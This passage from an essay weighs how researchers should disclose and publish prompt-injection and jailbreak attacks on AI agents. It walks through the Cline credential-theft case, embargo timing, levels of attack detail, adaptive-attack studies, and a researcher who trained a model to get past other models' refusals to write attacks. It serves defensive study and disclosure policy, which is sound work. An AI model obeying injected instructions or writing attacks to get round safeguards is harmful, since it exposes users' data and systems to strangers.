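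Meged objects to paying for each bypass separately, because a company can pay generously and close every case without changing the underlying design. He prefers how Google acknowledged a structural fault by calling its repair an "Update to the Trust Model". Google also published an advisory with the maximum severity score of 10. Meged builds automated attack tools for a company that benefits from interest in such faults, but his criticism does not depend on bad faith by Anthropic, and he says he saw none. A bounty programme could address his criticism by grouping reports by cause and paying extra to a researcher who shows that several past findings share a cause. The tester can help by stating the common cause in her report and asking the company to respond to it as well as to her example.

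### Did publication lead to the attack on Cline?

Cline is a coding agent with millions of installations. In December 2025 its developers added an AI agent to sort problem reports, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that a prompt injection in such a report could lead to the theft of the credentials used to publish Cline. An attacker could have used them to send a malicious update to every user.

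The accounts of the people involved put what followed in a different order from the common version. In that version, given in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Khan published the flaw on February 9 and an unknown person exploited it eight days later, which makes the case look like a warning against publication. The table draws on Khan's timeline in *Clinejection* (2026), Rizwan's account for Cline in *Post-mortem* (2026), and an investigation by the security researcher Michael Bargury, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026).

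| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| January 8 and 18 | He writes to a developer and then to Cline's chief executive; neither replies |
| January 28 | An unknown person submits a problem report to Cline that contains an injection |
| January 31 to February 3 | Cline's release system shows failures that Khan reads as signs of an intrusion |
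| February 7 | Khan's last email brings only a ticket number |
| February 9 | Khan publishes; within 30 minutes Cline removes the agent and starts replacing its credentials |
| February 10 and 11 | Someone tells Khan anonymously that he holds working credentials; Khan passes this on, and Cline replies that it has revoked them all |
| February 17 | Someone uses a credential that Cline had failed to revoke to publish an unauthorised version, which stays available for about eight hours |

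So the injection came 12 days before Khan's article. Cline had removed the vulnerable agent before the unauthorised release. The release depended on a credential that was still valid because someone at Cline had deleted the wrong one. According to Rizwan, the release installed a legitimate program that users had not asked for, and delivered no malicious code.

Bargury concludes that the intruder copied the attack from a repository where Khan had been testing it. Khan confirmed that the repository had been public until recently. The resemblance and the dates support the conclusion, but Bargury worked with an AI investigation tool and could not recover some of the deleted evidence. Nobody has shown beyond doubt that the person who submitted the injection in January also published the software in February.

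Publication may still have prompted someone who already held a credential to use it, but it also got the agent removed within half an hour, after private messages had achieved nothing in 39 days. Khan protected Cline's systems by testing on a copy of the project. His avoidable mistake was leaving his payloads where strangers could find them. Cline's were not monitoring its security inbox and then trusting a management page that did not list the exposed credential. Cline has since promised a formal process with deadlines for replies, and it now tests whether an old credential still works before it considers the replacement complete.

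### Which injections belong in private disclosure?

In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published in April 2025, Bargury argued that much of this process is wrong for prompt injection, which he says nobody can fix. In his view, blocking one prompt does little for users because researchers will find another, often on the same day. Calling the first attack fixed makes matters worse, because it hides from customers that an attacker who takes over their agent can do anything the agent can do. He considers that level of exposure a design choice by the vendor, which customers can judge only if they see what goes wrong.

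Bargury would treat injections as the security industry treats malware. Researchers who find a new virus share it, or a fingerprint of it, so that everyone can watch for it. They don't report it to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. Bargury keeps private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor can correct. Under his rule, Khan and Meged were right to report privately, but a tester who has only found a new wording for an old trick has no flaw to report to the vendor.

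A fingerprint can identify a malicious file without giving anyone a copy, but this works less well for prompt injections. A fingerprint of an injection's exact text fails as soon as an attacker rewords it, and a description detailed enough to catch the rewordings may also teach people how to write them. Single injections still have some value to a model's developer as training examples, even though none is a bug that can be fixed individually. The much lower success rates against the best agents in 2026 suggest that such training helps. A sensible compromise is to send injections to the developer in batches, grouped by trick, and to reserve the full process of embargo and advisory for flaws in a product.

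In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue for more private reporting, though of jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. They worry about inputs that get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks, and say that many companies have no proper channel for reporting them. Barton-Cooper sent one company evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for jailbreaks, but participants must sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it expressly consents to publication. The companies also grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish.

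The two authors ask developers to take four steps now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period, and can warn governments and other affected developers;
- publish the criteria for severity;
- accept reports all year and for many kinds of harm;
- share data on jailbreaks and defences with each other.

They eventually want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, and help researchers publish and get paid when the embargo ends. It would also publish statistics on how long each company takes to fix its models. Both authors find jailbreaks professionally and would gain from such a system, but the gaps they describe are consistent with the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

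Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it. This seems to contradict Bargury, partly because they are discussing different kinds of attack. Instructions for a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a filter can look for them in the model's answer, however the request was worded. But a forwarded bank statement looks the same whether the user or a stranger's email asked for it, so a filter cannot detect the attack from the output alone.

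The victims differ too, because members of the public can do little to protect themselves against someone else's jailbreak, while a mail assistant's user can disconnect his mailbox if he learns of an injection. This makes indefinite secrecy harder to defend for prompt injection. A tester should read a bounty programme's terms before she submits anything, because an open-ended confidentiality agreement could stop her from warning users and other vendors. The case for a clearinghouse applies to prompt injection more readily than the case for secrecy, since reporting a weakness shared by several models involves the same paperwork whether the attacker is the user or a stranger.

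### How long should an embargo last?

Embargoes of about 90 days are common, but AI tools have led some software maintainers to question them. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, asked on a security mailing list whether embargoes should be shortened or dropped. Researchers using language models were constantly sending his projects reports. He suspected that others with similar models could easily find the same flaws, and that details of a secret flaw in one customer's prompts might appear in an AI service's answers to another customer. He was tempted to treat every flaw found with a model as already discoverable.

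Greg Dahlman replied in *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026) that leaks through training should not be the main concern, because the list already limited embargoes to 14 days, far less time than a developer takes to train a new model. He also distinguished flaws that a small model can find on a home computer, which somebody else will probably find soon, from those that take tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. He mainly argued that AI had sped up finding flaws more than repairing them, and that dropping embargoes would turn every report into an emergency and slow maintainers down further. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) also counts coordinated disclosure among the basics that still work, though it predicts that reports, attacks and fixes will all come faster.

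That discussion concerned software flaws in general. For prompt injection, rediscovery is a strong reason for short embargoes, because an attacker needs only a chat window and some patience, and automated tools already find working injections by the thousand. The need to coordinate many vendors is a reason for longer ones. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes a flaw, unrelated to prompt injection, that exposes information through side effects of a model's operation. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and published in November. OpenAI and xAI had deployed defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. A 14-day embargo would have ended before any of these defences were deployed, and a 90-day embargo before Microsoft's. Other providers refused to act or never answered, and a longer wait would probably not have changed that.

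The Cline case shows the risk of waiting for a company that does not reply. A 14-day embargo would have ended on January 15, almost two weeks before the injection that Bargury found. If Cline had responded to publication on that date as quickly as it did in February, it might have kept the intruder out.

The length of the embargo should therefore depend on whether someone is working on a repair. For the mail assistant, the tester might propose 90 days in her first message and ask for a reply within two weeks. If none comes, she can take the report to CERT/CC instead. She can agree to a short extension if the operator shows her a repair it is still testing, and should shorten the embargo if there are signs that someone is already using the flaw. If the finding is a weakness of the model that nobody can repair, she should set a fixed date for the embargo to end, and the developer and operator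 can add what protection they can before then.

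## The case for and against publishing attack strategies

When an embargo ends, the tester still has to decide how much to publish. She could announce only that a stranger's email can make a mail assistant forward private messages, or she could also post the email she used. People who disagree about publishing attacks often have different levels of detail in mind.

### Five levels of detail

A publication can describe an attack at five levels of detail. The table applies them to the mail assistant.

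| Level | What the publication contains | Mail example | What an attacker still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Existence | The fact that a weakness exists, and what it puts at stake | An outsider can make this assistant forward private mail | Find the cause and a wording that works |
| 2. Mechanism | The general reason the attack works | The assistant follows requests it finds in messages, and sends mail to new addresses without approval | Find a wording that works |
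| 3. Abstract template | The structure of a successful injection, without its wording | A description of each part of the email and the order of the parts | Write the parts and try several versions |
| 4. Working attack | The exact input that succeeded | The test email | Change the recipient and send it |
| 5. Generator | A program that produces attacks | A program that writes emails, tries them on an assistant and keeps the ones that succeed | Choose a target and pay for the attempts |

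A harmless payload does not make an attack safe to publish. If a tester posts an email that only creates a calendar entry titled TEST-4417, she has published a working attack, because anyone can replace the payload with a damaging one. The harmless payload made her test safe while she controlled where the email went, and she loses that control when she publishes it.

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom names several of the dangers. An information hazard is a risk that true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The risk can come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, or from a general idea whose details a capable person could work out. Working attacks and generators are mainly data hazards, while a mechanism is mainly an idea hazard. Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which arises when someone draws notice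 to a possibility that is already public. An adversary has countless options, so a post that contains nothing new can still save him a long search by pointing out which ones work. Bostrom catalogues harms without weighing them against benefits, so his categories cannot settle whether to publish.

The level of detail published also determines which attackers benefit. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Publishing a new attack mechanism mainly helps skilled attackers who had not thought of it, while publishing an attack generator also helps people who could never have written an attack themselves.

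### Disputes about different levels

In November 2025 Disesdi Susanna Cox, who writes a newsletter on AI security, criticised AI red teams (specialists whom companies hire to attack their AI systems) that post libraries of their test prompts online. Daniel Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, replied that defenders need to understand how attacks work. He also wrote that the testers he knows don't publish any prompt that worked on a customer, and share only the technique or the type of attack.

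In much of this exchange, Cox and Miessler are discussing different kinds of material. Cox objects to publishing working attacks, while a large part of Miessler's reply defends publishing explanations of how attacks work. Neither wants a customer's unrepaired weakness published in a form that anyone can copy. They do disagree about general libraries of prompts. Miessler considers these a normal part of security work, and Cox thinks they endanger every client on whom a team has used similar prompts.

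The word "secrecy" can cause the same confusion. Bargury wants researchers to share successful injections as they share computer viruses. *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, from the research organisation TAIRC, would keep exact payloads private but publish the kinds of failure and their severity. A reader could agree with TAIRC about payloads and still think that companies reveal far too little about their failures.

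### Three premises for withholding

The case for withholding an attack has three premises:

- Publication helps attackers.
- Defenders cannot fix the flaw in time.
- Sharing the details with a smaller group keeps most of the benefit.

If all three are true, publication adds danger and brings little protection in return.

Cox argues that publication helps attackers by shortening their search. The number of possible injections is practically endless, so an attacker who guesses at random may take a long time to find one that works. A published prompt gives the attacker a starting point, and Cox thinks a slight change to it will almost always produce a new attack. Miessler objects that serious attackers have long known how to build programs that combine and vary prompts. He says he and many others can now get an AI model to build such a program with a single request.

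*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much published knowledge helps attackers. Its automated attack on an agent protected by a defence called MELON already succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time once it could draw on the paper and code that describe it. The experiment covered one defence on one model, and the attackers were experts. It also measured the value of knowing the defence, which may differ from the value of having someone else's attack.

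Miessler's objection is strongest for expert attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a publication by its effect on the most capable wrongdoers, because there are usually many others with less skill. Someone who cannot build an attack program can still copy an email. The premise is therefore convincing for working attacks and generators but weaker for mechanisms, especially since the general mechanism of prompt injection has been public since 2022.

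Whether defenders can fix the flaw depends on where it is. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing ordinary software flaws tends to help defenders because programmers can often write a complete repair within weeks and distribute it over the internet. They contrast this with master-key locks. In 2003, a researcher published a method for working out the key to a whole building from an ordinary key to one door. He said that the only fully effective remedy was to replace the system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

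Publishing a flaw in a physical lock is risky because locks already installed are hard to fix. Prompt injection poses a similar problem when the weakness lies in the model itself, as when an email makes the assistant leave an urgent message out of a summary. The comparison mostly fails for an attack that makes the assistant send a user's bank statement to a thief, because the operator can add an approval step on its own servers and every user gets it at once.

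Miessler adds that a defence does not have to be perfect, and that cutting the risk by 50% to 90% is still worthwhile. His figures are illustrative, not measured. Whether such a reduction lasts depends on the defence, since a reworded email may get past a filter but not past an approval step.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they wrote before anyone had named prompt injection, and their main examples were machine-written text and imitated voices, which exploit people's trust in what they read and hear. A company can't change that trust with a software update, as it can a mail assistant, so their conclusion applies only partly to prompt injection.

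TAIRC describes a concrete way to share attacks more narrowly. The tester writes a public report that covers the system and its version, the scoring method, the kinds of failure, the repairs and the remaining risk. The tester puts exact payloads, full transcripts and unrepaired attack routes in a restricted record for the people responsible for checking and repairing the system. This approach publishes roughly the first two levels and restricts the rest.

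TAIRC raises the best objection to its own restriction: companies have used security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, and they could use a confidential record to hide more. It therefore requires the public report to disclose that a serious failure occurred, name the affected version or kind of system, and state whether the agent completed the harmful action or another control stopped it. It also says independent reviewers with authorised access should be able to inspect or reproduce the finding.

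These duties do more to address the complaint about hidden results than to settle who should get access. A start-up may need the attack to test its own mail assistant, and a student with no institution to vouch for her may need it too. The material will probably leak if the organiser admits everyone with a plausible reason. Admitting only large companies would give the most protection to those best able to find the attacks without help.

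### Three premises for openness

The case for openness starts from different claims:

- Attackers can rediscover an attack cheaply, so secrecy protects little.
- Defences look stronger than they are when researchers test them only against weak attacks.
- Users need to know what risk they are taking.

There is good evidence that rediscovering an attack can take few resources. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic search for injections that used two small language models, each with about four billion parameters. One model rewrote the injection after each failure, and the other judged how close it had come to succeeding. With up to 248 attempts per task, one version of this search succeeded on 37 of 40 simulated tasks against GPT-OSS-20B, a downloadable model that OpenAI had trained to give priority to trusted instructions. Models as small as the two used in the search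 can run on an ordinary home computer.

However, these conditions favoured the attacker. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against another unprotected model. The attackers could also make hundreds of attempts without anyone suspending their account. The strongest commercial agents resist far more attempts, so a new attack on one of them may take much longer to rediscover.

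Even when attackers could easily rediscover an attack, the argument for publishing it is incomplete because, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, one must also ask whether defenders could find it themselves. If anybody can find the attack in an afternoon, so can the company that built the agent, and neither side would learn much from publication. Publication then matters mainly for people who would not have looked, such as a small operator who has never tested for prompt injection or a criminal who has never tried it.

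Researchers sometimes argue that withholding a finding is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this as a reason for an individual decision, because every group could use the same excuse, and together they would release something that none of them would have released alone. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to adopt.

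The claim about weak tests has the most evidence. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the original tests mostly used fixed lists of old attacks, or automated attacks not adjusted to the defence.

Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes the attack to suit the defence and learns from failures. Their automated versions repeat a cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results and keeping the promising ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

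Two defences against prompt injection that change how the prompt presents outside text let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For Meta-SecAlign, which trains the model itself, the rate rose from 2% for fixed attacks to 96% for adaptive ones. In a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

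CAISI found a similar gap in its 2025 tests, which TAIRC summarises. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new attack, which the testers had developed on a separate set of tasks. An operator who had relied on the 11% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. Their results therefore do not show that an ordinary criminal would succeed 90% of the time. A defence that forces an attacker to spend a day on each victim may still prevent a lot of crime. The researchers acknowledge that even the filters they defeated can stop unsophisticated attacks.

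Some researchers conclude that their findings and methods have to be public, because others would otherwise go on building defences that only appear to work. Someone who favours withholding could answer that only the people who test defences need strong attacks, and that a trusted laboratory could run the attacks and publish only the scores. This would work for a large company's product, but less well for the many research groups that propose defences, since each would have to wait for the laboratory and could not examine for itself why its defence had failed.

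The evidence also creates a difficulty for supporters of openness, because the publications most useful to defenders are often the most dangerous. A fixed list of working attacks is a poor test of a defence, since developers soon train on the list or block it. An attack generator is a much better test because it can adapt to each new defence, but it also gives the most help to unskilled attackers. The argument about weak tests is therefore not a good reason to post a library of old prompts.

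Nasr and colleagues' results also weaken one of Miessler's arguments against withholding attacks. He relies on partial defences to reduce the harm from published attacks, but many partial defences researchers have proposed fail against an attacker who adapts to them. His argument is more convincing for controls outside the model, such as limits on where an agent can send mail.

Warning users about the risk requires the least detail. A person deciding whether to connect his mailbox needs to know that an outsider may be able to obtain his mail, which version is affected and how to switch the feature off, but he does not need to see the email used in the attack. The best objection is Shevlane and Dafoe's, that "let the users decide" sounds less generous when users have no good way to protect themselves. This objection is fair for faked voices, since people cannot stop answering the telephone.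 A user can disconnect a mail assistant, but if he relies on it for work, the warning may only leave him with a problem that the operator should have solved.

A warning can also draw attackers' attention, as Bostrom's category suggests. But attackers who follow the subject already know that mail assistants are worth attacking, while many users do not. Withholding the warning therefore mainly deprives the people who would use it to protect themselves. Bostrom notes that attempts to suppress a discussion can backfire, because an adversary who discovers them may conclude that the idea is valuable.

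### Does a bigger collection of attacks make a better defence?

Developers train models on successful injections so that the models learn to ignore them. If more examples always produced a better defence, that would be a strong reason to publish as many as possible. He et al. tested whether they do, using RL-Hammer and PISmith, the two automated tools that each found thousands of injections, and a third tool of their own.

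Each tool attacked a small model on 560 simulated tasks, and the researchers kept every injection that worked. They then trained the model on each tool's collection separately, using both reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for finishing the user's work without obeying the injection, and supervised training, which had it copy the actions of a model that had seen no injection. They tested the results with three attacks that had not appeared in the training. The table shows how many of the 40 test tasks the most successful of these attacks hijacked, so a lower number means a better defence.

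| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection | The researchers' own collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, number of injections | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Hijacked after supervised training | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, number of injections | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
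| Hijacked after supervised training | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collections gave the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons with RL-Hammer, but the evidence for a pattern is limited. The largest gap was eight tasks, which chance could produce with so few tasks, and the other three gaps were one or two tasks.

The study also does not show that training on injections makes an agent easier to hijack than no training, because it compares training on one collection with training on another. In a separate test, one fixed attack succeeded against the untrained Qwen model 46.2% of the time, and 3.6% of the time after reinforcement learning on the researchers' own collection.

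The researchers' own collection was the largest of the three and gave the best results in every comparison, so size alone was not harmful. They designed their tool to look for variety. It used a language model to describe how each successful injection worked, and it earned an extra reward when earlier injections could not explain a new one. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a collection explained unfamiliar attacks, the tool's collection reached about 0.60 on Qwen, while RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stagnated or declined.

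This supports the explanation that the older tools kept finding the same few tricks in new words, but does not prove it. The collections also differed in size and in how the tools sampled them, and the scoring was done by a language model whose ratings nobody had checked against human judgment. Supervised training on either of the older collections also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the Llama model completed, from 40% to about 16%.

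If variety does matter more than quantity, the risks of publishing a large library of prompts outweigh the benefits. An attacker needs only one prompt that works, and a defender learns almost nothing from the thousandth rewording of it. A short description of each distinct trick would give developers much of what they need, because they can generate their own examples privately. This is a reason to publish mechanisms, and perhaps abstract templates, but withhold most working attacks. Small operators would benefit less, since many of them can't turn a description into a test.

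### How long does publication expose users?

A small model shows how the speed of attackers and the speed of repair affect the decision. All its numbers are invented. Count the days from the tester's discovery. Attackers would find the attack without her help on day R, the operator fixes it on day F, and she publishes it on day P. If publication does not change the date of the fix, it adds

min(R, F) − P

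days on which attackers can use the attack, provided this number is positive. The smaller of R and F matters because publication stops making a difference once attackers have the attack or the operator has fixed it.

Suppose a researcher discovers a flaw that nobody can fix and publishes the attack the same day. If attackers would otherwise have found it 7 days later, publication adds 7 days of exposure. If they would have needed 365 days, it adds 365. Waiting 90 days to publish reduces the added exposure to 275 days if attackers would have needed 365. If they would have needed only 7, waiting reduces it to zero, but attackers then have the attack for 83 days before users are warned.

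Publication can also bring the fix forward, because customers complain and the operator gives the problem more attention. Call the new date F′. If she publishes before attackers find the attack and before the fix arrives, the change in exposure is

min(R, F) − P − (F − F′)

Publishing therefore reduces exposure only if it brings the fix forward by more days than the days of exposure it adds at the start. The table shows the change in exposure over the first year if she publishes on day 0. In the last row, the operator adds a safeguard that stops 80% of attacks, so each day after that counts as a fifth of a day of exposure.

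| What happens to the repair | Attackers would find it on day 7 | Attackers would find it on day 365 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the flaw | 7 days more | 365 days more |
| The fix comes on day 180 either way | 7 days more | 180 days more |
| Publication moves the fix from day 180 to day 30 | 143 days fewer | 30 days more |
| Publication moves the partial safeguard from day 180 to day 30 | 113 days fewer | 97 days more |

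In the last two rows, the answer depends on how quickly attackers would find the attack themselves. If they would find it within a week, users gain far more from an early repair than they lose by giving attackers a week's head start. If attackers would need a year, the operator would have acted before they found it, so publication exposes users to an attack they might never have faced.

The last row also supports Miessler's point that publishing a flaw can be justified even when no complete fix exists. The benefit is smaller than with a complete fix, and it disappears if attackers quickly adapt to the safeguard.

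Publishing less detail can improve the result. Suppose she publishes only the mechanism on day 0, and attackers need 20 days to turn it into a working attack. If the fix still arrives on day 30, attackers who would otherwise have needed a year can use the attack for 10 days instead of 30. Those who would have found it in a week gain nothing from her publication, and the early fix leaves them 23 days instead of 173. In both cases, publishing the mechanism is better for users than publishing the full attack, provided it prompts the operator to act as quickly. That seems likely when the operator already has the full attack in a private report, because the public version then only has to add pressure.

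The model leaves out several things. A realistic estimate would need one date for when experts find the attack and a much later one for people who depend on what others publish. The model also treats each day as equally dangerous, although publication may attract many new attackers at once. It omits the benefit to other operators, who may discover that their products have the same weakness. The tester also rarely knows R. If her own search took an afternoon and a free tool, she should assume that R is small. If it took a team several months, she has a good reason to wait or to publish less.

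A researcher also should not count the effect of her private report as a benefit of publication. If that report already has the operator working on a fix for day 30, publishing will not bring the fix forward by 150 days. Publication does the most good when private messages have failed, as they had for 39 days in the Cline case.

### Do attackers reuse published injections?

There is little direct evidence of how often attackers reuse published injections. Cox reasons from the size of the space an attacker has to search, and Miessler from his experience as a tester. Miessler also says that research by his AI system gave mixed results that leaned towards openness. According to his notes, this research was a structured debate among more than 64 AI agents, which can collect arguments but cannot show what attackers have done.

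IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data* describes how criminals and governments have taken up older attack tools that security researchers released. Mimikatz, which extracts passwords from Windows computers, became common in state-backed intrusions almost as soon as it was public, and ransomware gangs have used professional testers' tools for controlling compromised machines. This history is good reason to expect that some people will misuse a published generator. It is weaker evidence about mechanisms and templates, because the older tools were finished programs that an intruder could run. Defenders also studied and used those tools, so the history does not show whether releasing them did more harm than good.

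The Cline case is closer to direct evidence. If Bargury is right that the intruder copied Khan's test injection, strangers do pick up working injections that researchers leave in the open, and can do so within weeks. But this is a single case, and the injection came from test files, not a published article.

Reuse of published attacks is hard to measure because attackers can reword an injection in seconds. A company that finds a similar text in its logs cannot tell whether the attacker copied it or thought of it independently. Victims often do not notice an attack, and a company that notices one may not announce it.

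Researchers could improve the evidence with another kind of canary. When they publish a working attack, they could include a distinctive phrase that the attack doesn't need, and ask mail services and other operators to search their logs for it. Matches would show that people had copied the text, though some would come from other researchers repeating the test. Finding no matches would not show that publication was harmless, because the search would miss every reworded version.

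## What researchers release, what they withhold and who checks

Researchers have to decide how much of an attack to release without knowing how often attackers reuse published attacks. The field has no single set of rules for this, so its norms are easiest to see in researchers' choices and the reasons they give for them.

### Five release policies

Wang, Jia and Gong (2025) attacked applications that combine text from many people, such as a shop's automatic summary of its product reviews, in *ObliInjection*. The attacker writes one review without knowing where it will appear among the others. Even so, one planted review among a hundred could make the application produce a summary describing the product as useless, and the attack worked nearly every time on most of the models tested.

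Owiredu-Ashley (2026) studied jailbreaks in *ADVERSA* but faced the same decision about release. The study trained a language model to attack other models in conversations of up to ten rounds. The attacking model succeeded in 4 of 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2.

The table compares these two policies with three others. Szczepaniak and colleagues built a generator that can combine interchangeable parts into about 800,000 trigger-based injections. Wu and colleagues showed that coding agents copy malicious code from planted tools into new ones. Hofer and colleagues adapted two automated jailbreak methods to prompt injection and tested them in AgentDojo.

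| Study | Released | Withheld | Whom the researchers told | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The method in full; code and data on request | Code and data from anyone who has not stated an intended use | Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon | Restricted access reduces misuse |
| Owiredu-Ashley | Test code, logs, scores and the attacking model | The attack prompts and two of the five goals | No developer | The tricks that worked were already public |
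| Szczepaniak and colleagues | Success rates for nine named products; a detector and the generator for vetted researchers | The dataset, the public release of the generator and the attack details for each product | The affected companies, a process still unfinished at publication | Companies need time to respond |
| Hofer and colleagues | Code, and the instructions for the attacking model | Nothing mentioned | Nobody mentioned | The methods were already public, and others need to test their own agents |
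| Wu and colleagues | The structure of the attack, weakened malicious code and a defence | Full-strength malicious code | No embargo | No single company could fix the weakness |

All five papers explain how the attack works and argue that defenders will benefit. Four withhold something closer to a finished attack. Their policies otherwise differ, and sometimes the same reason is given for opposite policies.

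### Where the reasons conflict

Wu and colleagues set no embargo because the weakness comes from a design that many agents share. Wang and colleagues exploited an equally general weakness, since any model that reads mixed text may obey part of it. They still wrote to seven companies, and were waiting for replies when they published.

However, researchers can notify developers of an attack without delaying publication. If no company can repair a weakness completely, researchers have a good reason not to hold a paper back for months, but that is a poor reason not to notify anyone beforehand. Wu and colleagues had a useful defence to send, a short warning that an operator adds to the agent's standing instructions. In their main tests, agents copied the malicious code on 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks without the warning, depending on the model, and on at most 1.8% with it. The largest developers could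 have added it before the attack became public.

In their favour, the researchers published the defence with the attack, so operators of every size could use it on the same day. Advance notice would have reached only the companies they thought to contact. The defence also withstood several attacks that they rewrote to get around it. However, they did not test it against an attack optimised for its exact wording, which the paper prints.

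Researchers also use "already public" to justify different decisions. Hofer and colleagues cite it for releasing their code, and Owiredu-Ashley cites it for not notifying the developers. But Owiredu-Ashley also withholds the exact prompts because they could help attackers. If the prompts are dangerous enough to withhold, the companies whose models they worked on would probably find them useful as training examples, and sending those companies the four prompts would have taken little effort.

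Owiredu-Ashley also makes an odd choice in withholding the working attacks but listing the model that writes such attacks among the things released. Under the five levels of detail, this withholds level 4 and publishes level 5. Anyone with enough computing power could use the model to write new prompts, and blocking the original four would not protect a developer from them.

Releasing a model trained to write attacks is sensitive partly because ordinary models often refuse to write them. Hofer and colleagues had one model write injections against another. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker, about 47% of the outputs they examined were empty or contained a refusal, and about 23% still were after they adjusted the set-up. Owiredu-Ashley reports that GPT-4 refused roughly 85% of requests to write attacks in early trials, and trained a new model to avoid this problem. Releasing such a model removes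 an obstacle that would otherwise slow an unskilled attacker.

It is uncertain how much the attacking model would help with prompt injection. It learned from jailbreaks, and in early trials of more than about 15 rounds it stopped pursuing its goal and began thanking its target for the conversation. Still, researchers who release an attacking model should consider what someone could do by combining it with code that is already public.

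Hofer and colleagues have a better case for openness, because a company that runs an agent needs a strong attack to test it. Their results also suggest that some released attacks pose little danger to the best models. Strings optimised against the small model Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But their second method needs no access to a model's inner workings and can search for attacks on GPT-5 directly. It succeeded in about 5% of attempts, and in about 30% of cases at least one of four attempts worked. The released code includes this search as well as its earlier results, so anyone who downloads it can look for new attacks.

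### Injections collected from the public web

Researchers who collect other people's injections face a different choice. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions aimed at language models. They added pages from two search engines that scan internet-connected machines. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 31,206 matches.

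Many matches were harmless, such as tutorials that quote an injection to explain it. The researchers grouped similar cases, and two reviewers labelled them, partly by inspecting pages in a browser. They confirmed 15,387 injections. In Common Crawl, these appeared on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million addresses searched.

Much of this material is repetitive, since 54 templates account for 95% of the cases. About 4,000 injections are meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to manipulate what a model reports about someone or something. In the researchers' 5,200 trials on 13 models, compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. Compliance was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the model received the page with its structure intact.

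These results are fairly strong grounds for publishing the templates. Anyone can already find the text on the web, and it seldom works. The paper prints the ten most common templates with placeholders for details such as the topic or the site to visit, so detector developers can see the pattern without a particular victim being identified.

Publishing the web addresses of pages that contain live injections could harm anyone who sends an agent to check them, and it could expose site owners to complaints about text that somebody else posted. But without the addresses, other researchers cannot check whether the reviewers labelled a page correctly or whether its injection is still there. Researchers could publish the injection strings and share the addresses only with people who want to verify the labels. Sharing a saved copy of each page would be safer still, because the checker would not need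 to visit the site.

It is also unclear whom to notify. Site operators themselves had placed 80.6% of the injections found in Common Crawl, so they do not need a warning. The rest came from people who had posted material, such as a job advertisement or a comment, on someone else's platform. Warning the platform's operator makes sense in those cases, because the operator may not know that the pages contain instructions to other people's agents.

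The collection cannot show how often attackers copy published work, because the researchers searched for phrases from papers, reports and public demonstrations, along with variations on them. This search favours familiar wording and would miss an injection that looked like an ordinary invoice or meeting note. Hofer and colleagues found that these subtler attacks were the ones that worked on GPT-5.

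### Does "available on request" work?

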